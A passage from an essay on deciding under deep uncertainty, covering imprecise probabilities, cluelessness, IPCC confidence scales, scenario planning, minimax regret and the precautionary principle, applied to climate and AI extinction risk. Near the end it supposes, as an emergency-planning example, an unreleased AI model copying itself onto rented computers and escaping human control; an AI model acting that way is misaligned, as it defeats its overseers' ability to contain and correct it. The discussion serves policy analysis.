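The last rule is the easiest to defend because it adds nothing to the evidence, but it gives no answer in the cases that people argue about. The statistician Peter Walley favoured a rule of this kind. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule is stricter and permits only options that are best according to at least one member. Suppose a half-measure costs $600 million and removes half the risk. It beats doing nothing only if the risk is above 1.2%, and beats the full measure only if the risk is below 0.8%, so it is never the best of the three options. Levi's rule would exclude it, but Walley's would not. Seamus Bradley discusses both rules in his thesis and, after looking at climate decisions, concludes that choices under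 such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

### Refusing a sure gain

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no rule of this kind can work. He imagines someone offering you two bets on rain tomorrow, one right after the other. You know about both in advance, and you care only about money. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather.

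Anyone with a single probability takes at least one of the bets, because A is worth having if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But if your range is 10% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from -$5 to $12.50, and that of B from -$7.50 to $10. The permissive rules then let you refuse A and, a moment later, B, which leaves you with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed you $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities.

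One repair Elga considers is to act on the midpoint of your range, which is 45%. But if the evidence can't justify believing 45%, it is odd for it to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Another is that refusing A could narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, so that you then accept B. But if refusing a bet can change your confidence in this way, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain, which is absurd. A third is to refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga replies that once A has gone, B offers the same money as if nobody had ever mentioned A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

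Elga accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the worst-case rule survives his objection. A person who follows the rule and looks ahead can see that if she accepts A, she will also accept B to lock in the $5, and that if she refuses A, she will refuse B and get nothing. So she accepts both. Chandler, among others, gives this reply in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

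The worst-case rule can also require people to pay to avoid information. Suppose you put the chance of rain between 10% and 80%, and a friend knows whether it will rain. She writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, hides which side is heads, and tosses it. Before you look, heads has a 50% chance, so a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50. If you see "yes", the coin landed heads if it will rain and tails if it won't, so your range for heads becomes 10% to 80%. If you see "no", it becomes 20% to 90%. Either way, the bet loses money in the worst case, so you would refuse it. Under the rule, you should therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. That would be an awkward rule for a government that needs to learn about a new danger.

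Others deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, call Elga's assumptions too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be ranked. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine could also make a series of choices that leaves her worse off, but few would conclude that she must have an exact exchange rate between them. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* answers Elga with a new rule, though according to the encyclopedia it may have trouble with a version of Ellsberg's choices.

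Governments have a simpler remedy, which is to consider the bets together. Every member of the committee judges refusing both to be worse than accepting both, so even the permissive rules exclude refusing both. The problem can still arise when separate offices decide. One ministry might reject a measure that helps only if AI is dangerous while another rejects one that helps only if AI is safe, even though adopting both would have guaranteed a gain.

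### When even the direction is unclear

If the range is wide enough, a person may be unable to say whether an action does good or harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves analysed this problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Helping someone across the road might delay a driver and change which child he later conceives, who might become a tyrant or a great doctor. Greaves thinks such effects needn't worry us, because we have no more reason to expect the tyrant than the doctor. The harder cases have serious arguments on both sides. For example, saving children from malaria changes the size of the future population, which could be good or bad in the long run.

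Andreas Mogensen combined this with the permissive rule in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He compared a charity that distributes mosquito nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Effective altruists think the nets do far more good. Mogensen argued that if the long-run effects count and our probabilities for them are imprecise enough, we can't say we ought to prefer the nets.

Suppose a grant is certain to save 1,000 lives, but could also raise or lower the chance of human extinction by up to one in a billion. If a quadrillion people could live in the future, the grant's expected value ranges from about a million lives lost to about a million saved, and the 1,000 lives hardly matter. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the change in extinction risk is worth at most eight lives, and the grant is clearly good.

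One response is to insist on exact probabilities. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 forum post named after a paper by Elga, uses that paper to dismiss the worry that impartial altruists can never justify preferring one action to another. An exact probability would produce an answer, but nobody could defend an estimate as precise as the choice requires. If the grant raised the chance of extinction by even one in a trillion, this would cancel all 1,000 lives saved.

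A government that mainly considers its living citizens avoids most, but not all, of this problem. Suppose an AI safety research programme might lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or raise it by 0.05 points by making AI more capable. Among people already alive, that is an expected gain of eight million lives or an expected loss of four million. Cluelessness is not a reason to do nothing either, because cancelling the programme also has unknown effects.

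### Likelihood and confidence

Experts who report to governments could leave the decision rule to ministers and just say how well supported their estimates are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses two scales for this. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) through "likely" (66–100%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). The confidence scale has five grades for a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

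The panel's 2021 report uses both a range and a grade of confidence to describe how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The "very likely" range is 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper. This tells a minister that the lower end is better established and that research might still change the upper end. The report also says that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high. It gives no probability for this because the panel had low confidence in how ice sheets would behave.

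On the panel's likelihood scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI would be "exceptionally unlikely" and the AI specialists' 3% "very unlikely" (0–10%). Confidence in either estimate would have to be low. Ministers may hear "low confidence" as "low risk", although it means that the true risk could be well above the estimate as well as below it. The panel normally gives a likelihood only to findings it holds with high confidence, unless it states a lower grade. A body that copied this practice for AI might often publish no number.

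The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed a way to use such grades, and has developed it with the philosopher Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who replied to Elga). They suggest that people should require more confidence in the judgements they act on when more is at stake. Since we are more confident of vague claims than of exact ones, this means using a wider range of probabilities when the stakes are high.

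Suppose an official has medium confidence that the risk of a flood is between 0.3% and 0.8%, but high confidence only that it is between 0.1% and 10%. A village can pay $10,000 to avoid a $1 million loss, and a country can pay $1 billion to avoid a $100 billion loss. In both cases, paying breaks even at a risk of 1%. The official uses the narrow range for the village and declines to pay. She uses the wide range for the country because the stakes are higher, and she pays if she follows the worst-case rule.

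This account sensibly explains why people want firmer evidence for large decisions, and it gives the IPCC's confidence grades a role in making them. It helps less with extinction, because the stakes are always as high as they can be and no one can say much about AI with high confidence, so the official always ends up with a very wide range. A costly ban also raises the stakes of acting, which widens the range without showing which worst case to guard against.

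### Three kinds of confidence

American intelligence agencies also give confidence levels, but their guidelines mix the number of sources, gaps in knowledge and the chance of deception into a single grade. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), object that one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. They propose three separate questions:

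- How reliable is the evidence? An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it.
- How far do reasonable people disagree? Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA team hunting him was 95% sure that he was there, while the agency's deputy director said 60%.
- How much would further study change the estimate? By the spring of 2011 the agency had run out of useful ways to learn more, and waiting increased the chance that bin Laden would leave.

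A grade of confidence can help policymakers decide whether to act now or look for more evidence first. In 2007 President Bush declined to bomb a reactor in Syria. Analysts were almost certain it was for weapons, but they had low confidence in that judgement because they couldn't find the rest of a weapons programme. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to keep looking.

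Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use these distinctions by giving 223 national security professionals hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. They separately varied the three kinds of confidence and the probability that the intelligence was right, for example that the hostages were in the compound. All four affected the answers. The prospect of learning more had its largest effect on whether people wanted to wait, as it should.

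The three questions help distinguish two estimates of similar size. Nugent and colleagues' rate implies about a 0.7% chance that an asteroid at least 140 metres across will hit the Earth between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI over the same period was 0.38%. The asteroid would probably devastate only a region, so this comparison is about the support for the two estimates, not the dangers themselves.

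| | Asteroid impact, about 0.7% | Extinction by AI, 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | High: thousands of known orbits and well-tested physics | Low: arguments, indirect comparisons and tests of weaker systems |
| Range of opinion | 0.08% to about 4% across estimates since 1941, but 0.3% to 0.7% among recent ones | Near zero to 1% for the middle half of superforecasters, 0.25% to 12% for the middle half of AI specialists |
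| Effect of further study | Large: surveys can find the remaining asteroids and calculate their paths | Small so far, but it may grow as AI advances |

The highest asteroid estimate is about 50 times the lowest, and the AI specialists' range is almost as wide in proportion. But the asteroid range covers more than 80 years of work using different methods, while the specialists' range leaves out the most extreme half of their estimates.

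Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of extinction by AI do poorly on the first two questions. Weak support makes a restriction harder to justify to the people who would lose by it, but it doesn't make the expected loss from extinction smaller. Someone who maximises expected value would choose the same single action whether a 0.38% estimate was weakly or well supported.

The third question affects whether a government should wait for better evidence. If nothing it could learn would change the estimate, it gains nothing by waiting. For AI, new evidence may change the estimate. The 2026 panel's median estimate for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, and it should be much clearer by 2030 which of those applies. But if progress is rapid, precautions may help most before 2030, so waiting would do the most harm in the case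 where the risk is higher.

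## What can be decided without probabilities?

A government that has no probability estimate it trusts, and can't wait for one, can still ask how each of its options would turn out in several different futures. Planners call these futures scenarios. Each is a consistent account of how the world might develop, and its writer need not expect it to happen.

*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, describes two uses for scenarios. They can alert decision-makers to developments that would threaten them or upset their usual assumptions, and they let people compare the consequences of different choices. Planners leave the decision-maker's own choices out of the scenarios, because she wants to test those choices against every scenario. They then vary the factors she doesn't control that matter most to her decision, and fix the others at a best guess.

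The mainframe company in Harford's column could have written two scenarios with the same total demand for computing, one in which customers bought mainframes and one in which they bought laptops and game consoles. A large new mainframe factory would have paid off in the first and been a disaster in the second. The company could have seen how much it depended on mainframes without knowing which scenario was more likely. But it would have needed at least a rough idea of how likely each was to decide how much to spend on developing small computers.

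### The emissions scenarios of 2000

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the coming century. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) says the IPCC's report argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. The panel used the scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C over the century. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C, and the new range caused controversy (IPCC, 2007). Some of the combinations behind the highest emissions, such as rapid growth in both income and population, seemed less likely than others, but the range did not reflect this.

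In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. He expected that users without probabilities would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. The panel's lead authors also thought that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast had enough support to pass review. They were especially doubtful about social and economic trends after 2050.

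Other researchers supplied probabilities almost at once. One team estimated a 90% range of 1.1°C to 4.5°C, and another got 1.7°C to 4.9°C, partly by treating 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how many scenarios of each kind people happened to write. If one of three scenarios has high emissions, high emissions get a weight of one third. Adding a second version of that scenario raises the weight to a half, although nothing in the world has changed.

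In 2004, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme took a position between the two sides. They argued that any single scenario has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, but that it can represent a group of similar futures, and people can judge one group more likely than another. This seems right, and it answers part of Schneider's complaint, though such comparisons give much less information than a probability for every temperature.

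The dispute returned with a later set of scenarios. The one with the highest carbon emissions, RCP8.5, dates from 2011 and had a successor, SSP5-8.5 (Cockerill, 2026, *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario*). Many people treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without climate policies. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two prominent American scientists who still defended that description in 2021. Users had in effect decided for themselves that an extreme scenario was the expected one, which is close to what Schneider had feared.

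In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called RCP8.5 highly unlikely and urged the IPCC to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert replied in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could give planners a false sense of certainty. But they agreed that the IPCC should say that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios. The two sides still disagreed mainly about how precise a statement of likelihood should be.

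In April 2026 the team designing the next set of scenarios dropped emissions that high. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) says they have become "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. Pielke agrees that the scenario is implausible but disputes that renewables or policies made it so. If he is right, the scenario was a poor guide from the start, but if Van Vuuren and colleagues are right, it may have been a fair warning of a future that people then avoided. Cockerill reports that one of the co-authors credits climate action.

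McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and had published no admission that its projections were wrong, contrary to President Trump's claim in May that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted this. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new highest scenario, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

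### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues call the usual way of using probabilities "predict-then-act". Experts first agree on how likely each future is, and officials then choose the policy with the best expected result. Lempert and colleagues accept that this often works well, but say it doesn't when experts can't agree. Officials may then believe whichever experts share their values. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* recommends starting with the policies and asking what would make each one fail. Robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, uses a computer to do this. The aim is to find a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures even if it is the best in none.

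Suppose a city gets 100 units of water a year from its rivers and uses 90. By 2050 the rivers could supply anything from 10% more to 30% less, and demand could grow by up to 30%.

1. **Propose options.** The city's first idea is a reservoir that would raise the supply from the rivers by a fifth.
2. **Run them through many futures.** Five values for the change in river supply (from +10% to −30%, in steps of ten points) and four for the growth in demand (0%, 10%, 20% and 30%) make 20 futures. A real study would use far more.
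3. **Find where each option fails.** With the reservoir, the city runs short in 8 of the 20 futures. Seven of these are among the eight futures in which river supply falls by 20% or more, so the plan's main weakness is drought.
4. **Revise.** The planners replace the reservoir with a recycling plant that produces 20 units whatever the weather. They then add a conservation programme that cuts demand by 15%, and test again.

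| Plan | Futures with a shortage, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No change | 14 |
| Reservoir | 8 |
| Recycling plant | 6 |
| Recycling plant and conservation | 2 |

The last plan fails only if river supply falls by 30% and demand grows by at least 20%. The city could guard against this with a desalination plant. If the plant costs $150 million and the shortage would cost $3 billion, the plant is worth building when the chance of those conditions is above 5%. The plan fails in 2 of the 20 futures tested, but that doesn't mean the chance is 10%, because the futures aren't equally likely and the count depends on which values the planners chose. The council still has to judge a probability, but only for one combination of events.

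Lempert and the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger used this approach in a 2002 study of how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Each strategy they considered combined a near-term rate of cuts with indicators that would signal when to change the rate. They found that the best choice depended mainly on the chance of drastic damage from climate change and the chance that the climate would become highly variable, and was largely insensitive to the other uncertainties they considered. They then worked out how likely these two dangers would have to be before a government should switch from their proposed strategy to one of the others. Officials who disagreed about the other uncertainties could therefore choose a strategy without resolving that disagreement.

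The result is only as good as the range of models and strategies analysts include. Lempert and colleagues admit this and say that their approach is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act, because people must decide openly which futures they will remain vulnerable to. They suggest that critics should ask which plausible models, values or alternative strategies the analysts left out. They also think predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can define the problem well, or where there are few ways to guard against several dangers at once.

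The method is harder to apply to extinction by AI because it requires calculating what each option would do in each future. For the city's water, this takes simple arithmetic. But nobody has a tested model of whether a given law would stop an AI system from escaping human control, so the analysts would have to estimate each policy's effects by judgement, even though they could avoid estimating the probability of each future.

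### Deciding in stages

Some decisions become easier if a government makes only part of them now. Lawrence and colleagues recommend this for rising seas. Estimates of sea level diverge widely after 2050, but flood defences take a long time to build and may last more than 50 years. With a plan called an adaptive pathway, a planner can choose short-term actions that keep later options open, then watch for signals that it is time to take the next action.

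The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, is a well-known example. The Thames Barrier has protected London from tidal floods since the early 1980s. The planners considered a rise in sea level of about 0.9 metres by 2100, and an extreme case of 2.7 metres. They worked out how much rise each possible measure could cope with, from higher river walls to a new barrier, and arranged the measures into alternative sequences. This let them avoid both building for the extreme at once, at great expense, and relying on the lower figure. The Agency monitors sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators, and reviews the plan regularly. It also tries to keep land free for defences it may need later.

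The trigger for each step has to allow for the time the step takes. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 25 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres in that time, so the government must decide on the replacement once the rise reaches 45 centimetres, 75 years from now. If the sea rises 15 millimetres a year, the government must decide at 22.5 centimetres, only 15 years from now. A trigger based on sea level alone could come too late, so planners also have to watch how fast the sea is rising.

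In its 2023 revision, the Agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also called for a decision by 2040 on what should replace or improve the barrier by about 2070. No one had to settle in 2012 how likely a rise of 2.7 metres was. But the approach works only if the danger gives years of warning, and an engineered pandemic might not.

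### Choosing the smallest regret

A government that cannot adjust its choice later needs a rule for comparing options across possible futures. One such rule is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any option would have brought in that future.

Suppose a government has three options for a new technology that may turn out to be mildly or severely dangerous. The losses are in billions of dollars.

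| Option | Loss if mild | Loss if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Restrict the technology | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Prepare for accidents | 8 | 40 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Preparing has the smallest maximum regret because, although it is never the best option in hindsight, it is never far from the best. Under the worst-case rule, the choice would be restricting, because its loss is never more than 30.

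Nobody used a probability to reach either answer. But if $p$ is the probability of the severe future, the expected losses are

$$\text{do nothing: } 100p,\qquad \text{restrict: } 30,\qquad \text{prepare: } 8+32p.$$

Preparing has the lowest expected loss only if $p$ is between about 12% and 69%. At 5%, doing nothing would lose 5 on average and preparing 9.6. At 80%, restricting would lose 30 and preparing 33.6. A government that follows minimax regret therefore acts as if it believes $p$ is within the 12% to 69% range. That may be reasonable if it has no idea what $p$ is, but it is harder to defend if every expert puts the severe future below 5%, because minimax regret does not use their estimates.

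Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. Suppose a total ban is proposed that would lose 50 in the mild future and 5 in the severe one. The smallest possible loss in the severe future falls from 30 to 5, so the regret of each existing option there rises by 25.

| Option | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
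| Do nothing | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Restrict the technology | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Prepare for accidents | 8 | 35 | 35 |
| Ban the technology | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The government rejects the ban but switches from preparing to restricting. Someone who wanted restrictions could get them by proposing a ban that nobody would adopt. Comparing expected losses never has this problem, since a new option doesn't change the expected loss of the others. Restricting is also a strange choice with the ban as an option, because at every value of $p$ either preparing or banning has a lower expected loss.

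One can defend the switch by saying that the ban shows how much of the severe loss was avoidable, and that a government should care about this. A government that accepts this defense would have to be sure it had listed every serious option before choosing.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a less mathematical rule for acting under uncertainty. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version of the precautionary principle does not determine which precautions are worth their cost, so officials may still need break-even probabilities.

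Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would prohibit an activity that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. The main objection is that precautions can carry catastrophic risks too. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson gave the example of drastic cuts in emissions, which could conceivably cause an economic collapse that leads to nuclear war. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to prohibit something, the principle prohibits both the emissions and the cuts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that strong versions are paralysing, because everything a government could do carries risks, including doing nothing. He thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks.

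The same difficulty arises with AI. A government that permits advanced development may allow a catastrophe, but if it stops development at home, a more reckless country may build the first superintelligent system. Suppose the first table had a third future, in which restrictions let a careless rival take the lead. In that future, restricting leads to a loss of 120, while the losses from doing nothing and preparing are still 0 and 8. The worst possible loss is now 120 for restricting, 100 for doing nothing and 40 for preparing. The worst-case rule therefore switches from restricting to preparing, and would do so even if the third future had a one-in-a-billion chance.

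In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, which applies the worst-case rule only when nobody has reliable probabilities, when people care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and when the other options could end in disaster. The second condition is hard to meet for AI if the technology could cure major diseases. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, which excludes Manson's nuclear war if it is far-fetched enough. This requirement is sensible, but people can't decide which threats are realistic without at least a rough judgement of how likely they are.

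### Good enough in most futures

Robust decision making usually uses a rule called robust satisficing. Instead of seeking the best result, the rule is to pick the option that is good enough across the widest range of futures. In the water example, that option is the recycling plant with conservation, which avoids a shortage in 18 of 20 futures.

In a 2022 paper, *Tough enough?*, Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad discuss two challenges to the rule. One is that it may seem sensible only because people implicitly assume probabilities. A plan that does well in 18 of 20 futures sounds reassuring if the 20 are about equally likely, but few people would recommend it if the council thought there was a 90% chance of one of the two bad ones.

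One objection to settling for a "good enough" plan is that some acceptable results are much better than others. Suppose two plans avoid a shortage in the same 18 futures, but the second leaves the city with far more water in several of them. Someone who only counts acceptable results has no reason to prefer the second plan. A planner could instead choose the plan that does best on a measure that also rewards robustness, such as minimax regret.

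Mogensen and Thorstad are more sympathetic to robust satisficing than these challenges suggest. They think arguments from decision theory and voting theory can help answer both. Each future can be treated as a voter who approves of every plan that is good enough in that future, and the plan with the most approvals wins. The votes count equally because that is a fair way to treat voters, which doesn't require assuming that the futures are equally probable.

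The comparison with voters is imperfect because analysts choose which futures to include, whereas voters exist before anyone organises an election. In the water example, analysts could have tested ten levels of drought and only one of plentiful rain. No obvious principle of fairness between futures rules this out.

### Planning for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, recommend resilience instead in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. This means policies that limit the harm from AI and help society recover, however the technology develops. Examples include requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and helping software developers use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They are wary of confining powerful AI to a few organisations, because society would then depend heavily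 on those organisations' safeguards.

Resilience resembles preparing in the regret table, since it leads to a fairly small loss if AI turns out to be mild. Its value in a severe future depends on whether society would have time to recover. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but no one can recover from extinction. If the loss from preparing in the severe future were 95 instead of 40, its largest regret in the original table would rise from 10 to 65, and a government following minimax regret would restrict the technology. Someone who expects AI disasters to start small and someone who fears a sudden takeover could therefore choose different policies without mentioning a probability, because they disagree about whether preparation works.

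If-then commitments are closer to the Thames plan. A company promises to take specified precautions, such as tighter security or a pause, if a test shows that its model has a certain dangerous ability. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests as tripwires rather than forecasts, because nobody needs to predict when a model will gain the ability. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in 2024, and leading AI companies have voluntarily adopted versions of it.

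The companies still need some idea of how fast AI is improving. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the measured ability doubles every six months, the company has to start work when the ability reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every four months, the company has to start at an eighth. The Environment Agency likewise needs some idea of how fast the sea is rising, but it can plan over decades and anyone can check a tide gauge. AI companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues report that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

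Competition is another weakness. Mengesha and colleagues note that the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. They argue that governments need commitments of their own. California has required AI companies to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's law will apply from January 2027. But these laws rely on a public body being able to work out what caused an incident and contain it.

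Their proposal, capability-based planning, starts from what a government must be able to do in a crisis. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency and the UK government already plan this way for other emergencies.

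The method has three stages. Planners first write a varied set of scenarios for four kinds of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features in advance and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, one feature is whether the AI has improved itself. The planners then list actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model already in use. For every scenario, they judge whether each action applies, whether a competent government could take it without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. Finally, they rank the actions by a rule that suits the government's aims, for example by counting the scenarios in which an action helps without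 doing serious harm.

Mengesha and colleagues have tried this on a small scale. They judged 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and present the results only as an illustration. Under nearly every rule, the most useful capabilities were mobilising public institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If this result held up, a government could start work before agreeing on how cautious to be. However, some of the agreement comes from the rules themselves, because most of them count an action only if it is at least moderately effective.

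The order changed when Mengesha and colleagues counted only actions that would alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use in 32%. They also judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need to be prepared in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government preparing them gradually might have 11 in place and still fail. They acknowledge that their method doesn't show how much to spend on each capability or when to start.

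### Which futures make the list?

The choice of scenarios can decide the result before anyone compares policies. American emergency planners once built a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues report that this skewed the list towards terrorism. They try to avoid this bias by choosing varied scenarios and stating in advance which features they will vary. But they classed 7 of their 28 scenarios as threats to humanity's existence. A government that counted all 28 equally would give such threats a quarter of the weight, though nobody has claimed that a quarter of AI crises would be that severe. Mengesha and colleagues accept that without explicit weights the make-up of the set "becomes the implicit weighting", and that adding weights would bring back the need to predict.

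Climate researchers have the same problem. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their new scenarios because, they say, the methods for producing them require judgements that few researchers share. Yet they include only plausible scenarios, which they define as those with a "non-negligible likelihood". They call this a subjective judgement, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. To leave out SSP5-8.5, they had to judge its likelihood negligible.

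Which futures to leave out also depends on the decision. *Global-Change Scenarios* explains that someone planning a harbour may reasonably ignore the very highest emissions if she expects alarmed governments to cut emissions before they get that high. A government deciding whether to cut emissions can't ignore the highest ones for that reason, because it would be assuming the cuts it has to decide on.

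A legislature considering restrictions on AI also cannot leave extinction out of the outcomes it considers by assuming that regulators will prevent it. It could leave extinction out because the chance is negligible even without new laws, but then it is relying on a very low probability. If it includes extinction and follows the worst-case rule, extinction will dominate the decision whether its chance is one in ten or one in a billion.
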